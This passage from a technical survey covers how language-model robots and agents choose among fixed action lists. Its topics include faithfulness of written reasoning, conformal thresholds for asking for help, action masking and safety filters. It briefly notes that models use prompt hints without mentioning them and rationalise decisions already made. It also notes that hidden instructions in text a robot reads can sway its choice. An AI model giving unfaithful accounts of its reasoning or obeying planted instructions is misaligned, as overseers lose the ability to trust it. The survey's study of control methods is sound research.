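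A tester can't add up every possible explanation, but can sample some and average the resulting scores. In this example, 20 explanations give an estimate with a standard error of 10.5 percentage points. Counting which drink the robot chose in 20 runs gives a standard error of 11 points, so scoring is only slightly more precise. Scores are most informative when the explanations leave the choice open. If 60% of them lead to a probability of 0.70 and the rest to 0.45, the average is again about 0.60, but 20 samples now give a standard error of under 3 points.

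Experiments by Okcu and colleagues suggest that an agent's written reasoning often determines its move. The researchers took reasoning that the agent had written for one situation and placed it after the prompt for another. The move that matched the inserted reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the move that the agent had originally made in the second situation received 0.13 to 0.17.

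### Does written reasoning reflect what drives the choice?

Even when an explanation strongly influences an action, an observer can't assume that it gives the real reason for the action. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects what actually produced the choice. An explanation can improve performance without being faithful, as Gammelli and Pavone (2026) point out for robots and vehicles in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* When people rated a driving model's written reasoning, higher-rated reasoning didn't consistently come with a better path.

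Mouseli and Moayedi provide the clearest evidence that reasoning affects a model's actions. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning written for the locked version, neither model moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, one model moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. In a separate test, filler text of the same length didn't bring the benefits of real reasoning, so those benefits came from the content. However, when the lock had changed since the model last received its value, swapping the reasoning made little difference to one of the two models.

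But the action didn't depend on every part of the reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to follow the plan at the end of the reasoning more than the facts given in support of it. (Those facts could still have mattered earlier, when the model was forming the plan.)

Other evidence suggests that the choice sometimes comes before the reasons. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that before a model has written any reasoning, its activations strongly predict whether it will call a software tool. When the researchers altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model's later reasoning often justified the new decision. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where they could find a sentence in which the agent committed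 to a move, the probabilities had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, so an observer could have learned the move from them well before reading it in the text.

*Fast ECoT* (2025) tests how much a robot model's written reasoning affects its movements. The researchers stop the model after each stage of reasoning, make it produce a movement, and measure how far this is from the movement it produces after all the stages. A large gap means that the remaining reasoning matters. In simulated tasks, the gap was notably small before the model had reasoned at all, probably because the researchers had built it from a model that acted without reasoning. Much of its written reasoning may therefore have had little effect on the movement.

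*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that help reconcile these results. Models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but their written reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to get the answer. Tracking a series of changes to file locks is hard without writing anything down, but working out that a spill calls for a sponge is easier, so a model's explanation for choosing the sponge deserves less trust.

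Requiring written reasoning can also make the stronger robot models worse, according to *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026). The paper describes a variant in which the model predicts the action first and explains it afterwards. The action probabilities then don't depend on a sampled explanation, but the explanation also can't influence the action.

### Inspecting an agent that generates its actions

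Most of the evidence above comes from agents that generate their actions. The agents in *Agent Behavior Maps* write their own commands, and the researchers score recorded actions separately. Okcu and colleagues' agent also writes its move, and an extra query produces the probabilities of the four possible moves. After the full reasoning, the top-scoring move matched the agent's move in all 1,276 decisions. At least in a world with four possible moves, an observer can get the same table of options from an agent that generates its actions.

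Reading the action probabilities requires access to the model's log-probabilities. *Agent Behavior Maps* covers only open-weight models because a commercial service that withholds the log-probabilities of a given text can't supply the scores. A scoring agent can't work on such a service, but a generating agent can, and an observer can run it repeatedly and count its actions.

One objection to scoring a generating agent is that the agent might give most of its probability to text outside the list, as LLaMA did in the chips example. This seems to be a smaller problem for newer models with clear format instructions. *Agent Behavior Maps* compared scores with and without a rule that blocked malformed actions. For six models, the rule changed the average log-probability of an action by no more than 0.03, so these models gave very little probability to malformed text. But a well-formed action can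 still be missing from the observer's list.

A scoring agent chooses its actions using the same numbers an observer sees, so nobody has to add a measurement or check that it matches the agent's behaviour. Every step also leaves a record of the rejected options. Distinguishing language errors from affordance errors, however, requires a separate estimate of what the robot can do. A developer could add such an estimate to a generating agent and use it to check each proposed step. The record would then show whether the robot could have carried out that step, but it would cover the alternatives only if the model generated them too.

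## When should the probabilities make the robot ask for help?

A robot can also use the action probabilities to decide whether to act or ask for help. If a user says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the two matching actions will probably have similar scores, and the robot could ask which bowl the user means. The simplest rule is to act if the top action has at least a fixed share of the probability, such as 80%, and ask otherwise.

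This rule works only if the model is calibrated, so that four in five of the choices it scores at 80% are correct. Language models often aren't calibrated, and the error can differ between settings. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) had the model Gemma 4 classify each instruction to a robot ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. When all ten answers were "clear", the highest confidence this measure allows, the verdict was wrong for 38 of 199 household instructions, although some of the reference labels may be debatable. It was right for all 42 instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. A cut-off on the vote can't separate these two settings, because the vote is ten out of ten in both.

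*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tested Gemma3-1B, a small model that had to choose among the six commands of Carta and colleagues' grid world. Before any training on the task, the model gave high confidence to a wrong action on every test question. A robot that asks for help only when confidence falls below a fixed cut-off would have acted on those mistakes without asking.

### Setting the cut-off from past cases

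Ren and colleagues call their system KnowNo, from "know when you don't know". It leaves the model's probabilities as they are and chooses the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method based on how the model scored the correct answer in past cases. At each step:

1. The software reads the model's probability for each of the five lettered options, which are the four next steps that the model wrote and "an option not listed here", in shuffled order.
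2. Every option that reaches the cut-off goes into a set.
3. If the set has exactly one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks from the set, or stops the robot if the right action is missing. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action.

To set the cut-off, the designer collects *N* cases and labels the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Write *f(x)ᵧ* for the probability that the model gives to option *y* in situation *x*. Each past case gets the score

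$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

where *yᵢ* is the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. The designer also chooses a tolerated failure rate, *ε*. The software then takes the quantile of the scores at level ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N, where the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, it sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉. Call this value *q̂*. The set for a new situation is

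$$C(x) = \{\,y : f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

and it contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − *ε*.

The proof is mostly counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the *k*th lowest old score is therefore at least *k*/(*N* + 1), which is at least 1 − *ε* by the choice of *k*. When the score is that low, the correct option reaches the cut-off.

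This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model gives the correct options low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off, so more options enter the set and the robot asks for help more often. At a 95% target, the cut-off for the untrained Gemma3-1B was so low that all six actions stayed in the set, and the robot needed help at every step.

### Two bowls

In an invented example, a designer has nine past cases and tolerates failure in 20% of new ones. In the past cases, the model gave the correct option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are one minus these, from 0.05 to 0.90. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, the software takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.70, and the probability cut-off is 0.30.

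| Option | Probability | In the set at an 80% target? | At a 90% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.34 | yes | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.12 | no | yes |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.04 | no | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | no | no |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had named the plastic bowl, the first option might have had a probability of 0.65 and no other option more than 0.20. The robot would then have acted, although the fixed 80% rule would have made it ask.

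A 90% target lowers the cut-off to 0.10, which adds a third option. A 95% target requires at least 19 cases. With only nine, the software would need the tenth-lowest score, which doesn't exist.

The guarantee is also only an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so a particular small set can fall well short of it. With nine cases, there is about a 7% chance of drawing a set that covers the correct option less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by using 400 cases and calibrating at about 89%, the level they need to be 99% sure that their particular set delivers at least 85%.

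Longer tasks need another change because each step depends on what the robot did earlier, so the steps aren't independent cases. Errors also accumulate, and even five independent steps with 95% coverage each would give only 77% for the whole task. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to any of its correct steps. If the correct option clears the cut-off at that step, the correct options at all the other steps do too. The drawback is that the hardest step also lowers the cut-off for the easy ones.

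### How often the robot asked

Simple Set, KnowNo's closest rival in Ren and colleagues' experiments, uses the same letter probabilities but treats them as accurate. It adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes the target. The researchers first compared the methods in a simulation with blocks and bowls, where users said things like "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set.

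Another competing method asked the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted the answers. It did well when the target success rate was modest, but sometimes the correct option never came up in 20 tries. That option's estimated probability was then zero, so raising the target didn't help. Of two other methods, one had the model list the plausible options and the other had it declare itself "certain" or "uncertain", but neither lets the designer choose a success rate.

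On real robots, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set's target until its planning success matched KnowNo's, so that the help rates were comparable.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
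| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

With a 75% target, Simple Set would have asked for help at 87% of the sorting steps. Treating the probabilities as accurate made the robot too cautious here, the opposite of the problem with Gemma3-1B.

KnowNo still asks for help often. In the sorting task, it asked at least once in 92% of the 50 trials, partly because the researchers revealed only some of the user's food preferences and the robot often had no other way to learn the rest. In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because its skills worked about 86% of the time.

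Ren and colleagues also repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the letters D and E. It still reached 87% success, but it needed help with 86% of the tasks.

They also tested the kind of score SayCan uses, the probability of an action's whole text, with the same conformal method and 85% target. These are the resulting help rates.

| What the user left vague | Letters | Whole text, raw | Whole text, averaged per token |
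|---|---|---|---|
| Names of objects and colours | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Position | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number of objects | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Whole-text scores did worst where the options differed most in length, but averaging per token, which should correct for length, didn't help. A likely reason whole-text scoring does worse than scoring letters is that its prompt doesn't list the options, so the model can't compare them side by side.

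### What the guarantee doesn't cover

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo as a way to limit risk when individual actions can't be checked. For example, no sensor can detect which bowl the user means, so KnowNo controls the overall failure rate instead.

That share is an average over clear and ambiguous requests. If four fifths of the requests are clear and the robot gets 98% of those right, it can reach 85% overall while getting only a third of the ambiguous ones right. A set with one member also doesn't prove that the request had one meaning. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer" with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. Only the option of putting the Coke in the top drawer passed the cut-off. The user did want that, but Ren and colleagues say the robot didn't ask because the model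 was biased towards top drawers.

New tasks also have to come from the same source as the calibration cases. A cut-off calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop, or in the same kitchen once its users ask for different things. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that this assumption is less plausible for agents that act in sequence. KnowNo partly addresses this by treating each whole task as one case, but the tasks themselves must still be interchangeable.

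The person has to answer correctly too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes a test with a scripted helper that is only 80% reliable, on the grounds that using a perfect helper would presuppose that asking is worthwhile. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help on about 67% of its tasks, so a person who was wrong a fifth of the time could have spoiled up to 13% of all tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot's skills work.

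### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to teams of robots in a simulated home. The system returns to scoring every action on a prepared list, which has 28 actions such as going to the fridge or grabbing the tomato. Fifteen robots choosing jointly would have about 5 × 10²¹ combinations to score, so the robots take turns instead. Each robot's prompt includes the choices made before it, and a step needs only 420 scores. If a robot's set contains more than one action, the team can first redo the step in a different order, which settled two of five such cases. If the robot is still unsure, it asks a person.

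With GPT-3.5, success targets of 90% and 95% gave success rates of 94.6% and 96.6% on 110 tasks, and the robots asked for help with 4.4% and 8.1% of their decisions, respectively. A ten-step plan for three robots has 30 decisions, so even the lower rate means more than one question per plan on average. At the 95% target, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters asked for help with 15.6% of decisions, and the older Llama 2 with 7 billion asked for help with 40%. These rates aren't comparable with KnowNo's, because most of the instructions named the objects and places.

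Wang and colleagues also tried KnowNo's approach of having the model write four options, each covering the whole team. The options included a valid one at 95% of steps with one robot, 48% with three and 20% with ten. Asking for ten options instead of four made no difference with three robots. When every option is wrong, no cut-off can fix the problem, because a person asked for help has no valid action to choose. The prepared list avoided this failure for teams.

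### Training the model to need less help, or to ask

A robot with a weak model has to ask for help more often to make up for the model's errors, and one remedy is to train the model. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct action. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty when a wrong action clears the cut-off along with the right one, and it recalculates the cut-off as the model changes.

| Gemma3-1B, 95% target | Steps with a question | Tasks with no question | Tasks with a correct plan |
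|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary training | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
| With the added penalty | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

Ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement. The researchers then tested the same cut-off on a different grid, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Success stayed above the target, at 98.1%, and the share of steps on which the robot asked for help fell to 6%. This is encouraging, but the new grid was also smaller and may have been easier.

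*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes asking one of the robot's actions instead of using a cut-off to decide when to ask. In its task, Ask-to-Act, a user in a simulated home wants "the cup", and the robot has to search for the cups with its camera and find out which one the user means. At each step, the robot generates either one of 116 skills or a yes-or-no question about an object's appearance, size or location, which a simulated user answers.

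A small model learned by reinforcement learning. It received rewards for finishing the task, reaching intermediate goals and asking useful questions, and penalties for each step and for exceeding a question budget. Another language model, with full information about the home, chose in advance which goals and questions to reward. Some of the success rates follow.

| Agent | New homes | New kinds of ambiguity |
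|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, all rewards | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| Same, without the question reward | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Same, rewarded only for finishing | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation of about 40,000 successful runs | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o with a complete text map and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% |

In the last row, GPT-4o had to explore to fill in the map, and its success rate fell to 61.8% and 49.2%. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the objects.

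In new homes, the trained agent asked about 2.6 times as many questions as its tasks required. A larger question budget during training raised its success rate, but changing the budget means training the agent again. With KnowNo, the designer only has to change *ε* and recalculate the cut-off. The trained agent also has no guaranteed success rate.

### Thresholds on newer models

*AmbiK* (2025) tests three conformal methods and two simpler ones on several models, using 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks paired with clear versions. All five methods generally did poorly at detecting ambiguity. This is compatible with the conformal guarantee, because a robot can reach its target success rate by asking for help on clear tasks too.

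Derner used some of these tasks in November 2026 to test Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a short reasoning step. Only Gemma 4 without reasoning returned usable token probabilities, so Derner mainly measured confidence by a vote over ten sampled answers. On the calibration instructions, the vote was unanimous 74% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, so few instructions had intermediate confidence scores that a cut-off could separate.

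Derner also objects that a success target ignores how serious an error is. KnowNo counts the wrong soda and the metal bowl in the microwave as one failure each. *CATWAY* instead deducts 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for an ambiguous one, 3 for an infeasible one and 1 for a needless question. If an instruction is clear with probability *p* and otherwise ambiguous, acting loses 5(1 − *p*) points on average and asking loses *p*, so the robot should act when *p* is above 5/6. If the instruction might instead be unsafe, *p* must be above 18/19, or about 95%.

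Derner fitted each rule that needed fitting on 432 household instructions and then left it unchanged. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

| Rule | Answers needed | Household | Two new robots | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the action | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Same, with the costs in the prompt | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Conformal set from the vote | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
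| Lowest expected cost, from the vote | 10 | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Lowest expected cost, from stated probabilities | 1 | 0.393 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| *CATWAY*, vote plus ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |

The conformal rule transferred well, although Derner measured cost rather than coverage, and the instructions for the two new robots were easier. Neither the conformal rule nor *CATWAY* allowed any of the 142 unsafe instructions to be carried out. But on the household test, *CATWAY* asked for help with 29% of instructions and immediately carried out only 72% of the clear ones, compared with 23% and 92% when the model simply named the action.

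The vote alone did badly with the expected-cost rule because of a very small difference in calibration. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, a unanimous "clear" vote left a probability of 3.8% for each of the other three verdicts. Acting then had an expected cost of 28 × 0.038, or 1.06, compared with 1.00 for asking, so the rule asked about every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote. If the probability had been 3.4%, the rule would have acted on all of them.

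Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state its probabilities. This takes a tenth as many answers as the vote, needs no access to log-probabilities, and did about as well as *CATWAY* on the smart-home instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a related prompt in which the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the goal leaves open, and must ask if the rating reaches a preset threshold. That threshold needs checking against cases with known answers just as much as a threshold on token probabilities does.

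## How far does a fixed list of actions keep a robot under control?

A robot that chooses by scoring never takes an action outside its list, whatever the prompt contains. This follows from the last step of the procedure. If *L* is the list and *s(a)* is the score of action *a*, the software picks

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in L} s(a)$$

and the result belongs to *L* even if the scores are nonsense. It also belongs to *L* if the software draws an action at random according to the shares. A user can demand the vacuum cleaner, or someone can hide an instruction in text that the robot reads, but the most either can do is change which listed action wins.

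Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, state the same property for a robot in which a learned model ranks candidate movements and a separate, fixed safety check decides which ones the robot may make. However poor the learned model is, it can only reorder the movements that pass the check. They add that this doesn't make the robot physically safe, because the check can miss a load its designers didn't model, a blind spot in the sensors or an obstacle that bends.

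A fixed list of skills guarantees only that the robot will run a controller whose label is on the list. While running the controller for "pick up the sponge", the arm may still hit the glass next to the sponge.

### Generating an action and then checking it

An agent that writes its own actions can have the same guarantee if software compares each reply with the list and refuses to run anything else. In an idealised case, the two methods even choose alike. Suppose the software keeps drawing replies to the same prompt until one exactly matches a label. The probability that it ends with action *a* is

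$$\frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b \in L} P(b)}$$

which is the raw share that *a* gets from scoring. In the three-skill kitchen example, the sponge would win 92.3% of the time either way. But the three labels had only 0.65% of the model's probability between them, so the robot would need about 154 replies on average to get one match. A newer model with clear format instructions should need far fewer.

A scoring agent always has an action after a known amount of computation, but a generating agent can reach its limit on tries without finding an acceptable one. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) presents an agent that proposes five candidate movements at a time and screens them all before moving. It can generate more batches, up to a set limit, before it uses a fallback, and each batch adds delay.

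Many systems also tell the model why they refused its action, which changes the prompt for the next try. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works when the model gets two more tries. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent corrected itself in 52 of 59 cases. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated laboratory, it did so in only 60 of 171, even though the prompt contained the exact rule it had just broken. A scoring agent with the same rule would have taken the highest-ranked action that was still allowed, even if that action was a poor one.

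### Adding, removing and weighting actions

To add a skill to SayCan, a designer supplies a label, an affordance and usually a few examples for the prompt. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills this way and found no loss in performance on other instructions. They wrote the affordance by hand, as a rule that treats every drawer skill as possible when the robot is next to the drawer. "Close the drawer" therefore gets the same affordance whether the drawer is open or shut, so getting the order right depends on the language model.

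A designer can also delete a skill permanently or mask it, which means removing it only while some condition holds. The kitchen example below shows the effect of removing one action.

| Action | String probability | Share with all three | Without "open the drawer" | Without "find a sponge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find a sponge | 0.0060 | 92.3% | 96.8% | removed |
| open the drawer | 0.0003 | 4.6% | removed | 60% |
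| find an apple | 0.0002 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 40% |

Removing the drawer leaves the odds of the sponge against the apple at 30:1, and removing the sponge leaves the odds of the drawer against the apple at 3:2. Each score depends only on the prompt and the action's own label, so removing an action changes only the total that the software divides by. The same is true of length-normalised scores and of scores multiplied by affordances. A designer can therefore calculate the effect of a removal in advance, which isn't possible with an edit to the prompt.

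Removing an action can change the relative odds of the others if the prompt itself lists the options. In GLAM, the grid-world method of Carta and colleagues, the prompt opens with a line naming the possible actions. Deleting "drop" from that line changes the text before every label, so all the probabilities can change. The designer could instead keep the line and only stop scoring "drop". This preserves the odds among the other actions, but the prompt then lists an action that the robot can't take.

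Carta and colleagues trained agents on a navigation task with only the three useful actions, with three useless ones added, and with six useless ones added, including "sleep" and "think". The language-model agent learned about equally fast in all three cases, while the other agents did worse as the list grew. This is reassuring about long lists, but it came from two training runs per setting. The experiment also measured success, not whether the odds between the useful actions stayed the same.

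Software usually masks an action by replacing its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which four actions each have a 25% probability, and masking one raises the other three to 33% each. The paper also compares masking with penalising invalid actions during training, using a small strategy game in which workers gather resources. On the largest map, agents trained with a mask earned an average reward of 40, while agents trained with penalties earned at most 0.5.

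But the agents trained with the mask hadn't learned to avoid invalid actions, so a designer who relies on a mask has to keep using it after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the average reward on that map fell to about 17, and the agents tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

Penalties also don't guarantee that a model will choose only allowed actions. *VAM* (2026) describes chess training in which a move outside the allowed set incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can still choose such a move, and only an infinite penalty would be equivalent to a mask.

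A designer can also multiply the score by another factor, such as an estimate of how safe the action is. Suppose a risky action has a language score of 0.60, an affordance of 0.90 and a safety estimate of 0.05, for a product of 0.027. A safe alternative with a language score of 0.02, the same affordance and a safety estimate of 1 gets 0.018, so the robot takes the risky action. The safety factor of 0.05 divides the risky action's score by 20, which isn't enough when its language score is 30 times higher. Any action the robot must never take therefore needs a mask, which is the same as a factor of zero.

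### When every option is bad

The last column of the table above shows that removing the sponge raised "open the drawer" from 4.6% to 60%. Opening a drawer didn't become more useful for a spill, but some action has to rank first. The same thing happens when the right skill was never on the list.

Masking every action is worse, because the robot then picks a forbidden one. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a mask reduces the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero only if at least one valid action remains. If all four actions in Huang and Ontañón's example had the same huge negative score, the softmax would again give each of them 25%, and the robot would choose among them at random. The list therefore needs an entry that is never masked, such as "stop" or "ask".

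A fixed list can include an option for when none of the other actions is suitable. SayCan's "done", which has a fixed affordance of 0.1, partly serves this purpose, and KnowNo's menu includes "an option not listed here". *LCO* (2026), a safety filter for language-model agents, has a model return the number of the best candidate action, or −1 if all of them are significantly unsafe. The filter still relies on the model's judgment of what is unsafe.

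Zhong and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. If no candidate movement passes the safety check, the robot works through four responses until one succeeds:

1. It brakes, using a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for every state in which the robot may operate.
2. It backs up to the last position where it had a permitted movement.
3. It generates a larger and more varied set of candidates over a shorter time span.
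4. It asks a person to take over by remote control.

One proposal is that developers publish both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses each response, because a robot that avoids collisions by constantly stopping isn't much use.

A rule like this takes effect only when the checks forbid every action. If the sponge is gone, the robot is still permitted to open the drawer or find an apple, so it would do one of them. To prevent this, the designer needs either a stop option scored alongside the other actions or a threshold for asking for help. If the language model scores "ask for help" as text, the score also depends on the phrase's wording and length, as it does for any other label.

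### Permitted actions in the wrong place or order

Deleting an action from the list bans it everywhere, but many actions are dangerous only in some situations. Putting down a dishcloth is fine on a counter but a fire risk on a hot stove. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) gives the software example of changing a website's settings, which is harmless when the site's owner asks for it but can be a security breach when someone else does.

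Steps that are harmless separately can also do damage together. A robot might put a dishcloth on a cold stove and later turn the stove on. SayCan's affordance score for turning on the stove only estimates whether the skill will succeed, so the cloth wouldn't lower it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem in ScienceWorld, where it causes failure rather than injury. In some tasks, the agent has to select the thermometer before the object to be tested. It needs both actions, so neither can be removed from the list, but doing them in the wrong order can end the attempt immediately. A mask can prevent this only if it accounts for what the agent has already done, and only if a person or program has worked out the rule.

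### Removing options before the model chooses

In August 2026, Ashkenazi and colleagues described a system that removes skills that can't work at the moment. It's part of a customer-service chatbot at Wix, a website-hosting company. Like a robot with a fixed list of actions, the chatbot has to pick from a list of prepared skills, some of which will fail in the customer's current situation.

The study covers ten skills related to domains (website addresses). A first filter finds messages about domains without looking at the customer's account. A second filter, the executability gate, checks the account and removes every skill that would fail. The language model then decides whether to use one of the remaining skills. The gate's rules come from the skills' own code, which already stops a skill under certain conditions, such as when the customer lacks a paid plan. The gate tests the same conditions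 before the skill runs.

Over about a month, 174,927 messages passed the first filter. With ten skills each, that made 1,749,270 options. The gate removed 59.4% of them, leaving an average of about four skills per message. The share removed ranged from 28.1% to 94.1% depending on the skill.

Ashkenazi and colleagues replayed 1,000 conversations with all ten skills available to test whether the model would have avoided the blocked skills anyway. They picked conversations in which a relevant skill had been blocked, so these were riskier than usual. The model chose a previously blocked skill in 78 of them, or 7.8%. The replays stopped at the model's choice, so they don't show what would have happened to the customers.

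The gate never removes a skill that could have worked, as long as its conditions still match the skill's code and its account data is up to date. A skill that gets through may still fail for another reason or be the wrong one for the request. Ashkenazi and colleagues also warn that hiding a skill does not replace checking permission again when the skill runs.

The second condition would be much harder for a robot to meet. The chatbot can look up whether a customer has a paid plan, but a robot has to judge from a camera image whether a drawer is open. If it judges wrongly, the gate will remove a skill that would have worked or leave in one that won't.

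### Learning rules from failures

*MetaAct* adds rules as the agent makes mistakes. A language model compares failed runs with successful ones, then fills in a form to define a rule. There are six types of rule, including one that requires an action to come before another and one that blocks an immediate repeat of an action that changed nothing. A fixed program converts the form into a check. If the agent chooses from a list, the check acts as a mask that removes actions that break the rule from the list, and if the agent generates its actions, the check rejects any that break the rule and returns an explanation.

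Before a check goes into use, the software tests it on recorded runs. The check must block an action in at least 30% of the failed runs. It may block no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect, and no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

Zhao and colleagues compared these checks with the same rules written into the prompt.

| | ScienceWorld: runs that broke a rule | ScienceWorld: average score | WebShop: runs that broke a rule |
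|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 70% | 44.5 | 40% |
| Rules in the prompt | 70% | 44.3 | 39% |
| Rules as checks | 0% | 54.6 | 1% |

The 0% violation rate is partly built in, because the audit used the same checks that had blocked the actions. In a separate test of several versions of the system, the full version still had a violation rate of 16.7%, perhaps because that test counted other rules too. The 70% rate with rules in the prompt is more informative, because it shows that giving this model a correct rule didn't make it comply. The ten-point rise in the average score is also a real gain, although the agent still completed only 36.7% of the ScienceWorld tasks.

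With another model, GPT-4.1-mini, explaining a refusal raised the ScienceWorld score by 5.7 points but did not prevent all violations. Combining the explanation with masking raised the score by 8.6 points and prevented all violations.

Learned rules can also block good actions. An early version for WebShop learned only from failed runs, and its rule blocked 61.4% of successful runs. The replay test catches many such rules, but the problem grows as more rules are added. When Zhao and colleagues combined about 33 rules, the share of blocked actions rose from 35% to 45%, and it reached 51% when the rules overlapped.

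### Checking whole plans after the model writes them

In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) let a model write several complete plans and then choose among them. For a robot, hard checks first remove any plan that has the wrong format, names an object that doesn't exist or requires the arm to reach somewhere it can't. If no plan passes, the system abstains.

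Softer checks then rank the remaining plans. Each check gives a plan a value between 0 and 1, and the plan's total is

$$S(a)=\sum_v w_v \log p_v(a) + \sum_k \lambda_k \log c_k(a)$$

where the *p* values are ordinary checks, the *c* values are safety checks, and *w* and *λ* are weights. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second sum, which would reward dangerous plans, but its explanation makes clear that danger should lower the total.)

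One safety check is the distance *d* between the gripper and the nearest fragile object. A formula turns it into a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-d_0)/s}}$$

For example, with *d₀* set to 10 cm and *s* to 2 cm, a plan that stays 14 cm away gets 0.88 and one that comes within 6 cm gets 0.12. If *λ* is 1, this check puts the closer plan 2 points behind, so it can still be chosen if it scores more than 2 points higher on the other checks.

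Ramesh and Huang tested this on 15 simulated scenes with 12 plans for each. They checked the plans symbolically and didn't run them on a robot. The table compares the first plan each model wrote with the plan the system selected.

| Model | First plan: reaches goal | First plan: safe | First plan: both | Selected: reaches goal | Selected: safe | Selected: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 93% | 87% | 80% | 100% | 87% | 87% |
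| InternVL3-38B | 100% | 87% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 100% | 87% | 87% | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Pixtral-12B | 87% | 93% | 80% | 80% | 87% | 73% |

Selection raised the combined measure by one scene (almost seven percentage points) with Qwen and lowered it by one with Pixtral, so it made no net difference across the four models. This is partly because the plans lacked variety. In each of 13 of the 15 scenes, all 12 of Gemma's plans were identical, so there was nothing to choose between.

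Two of Qwen's scenes had no safe plan. In both, the system ranked the unsafe plans and picked the best one instead of abstaining, because distance from fragile objects was a soft check and the unsafe plans passed all the hard ones. If a minimum distance had been a hard check, the system would have abstained, leaving those two tasks undone.

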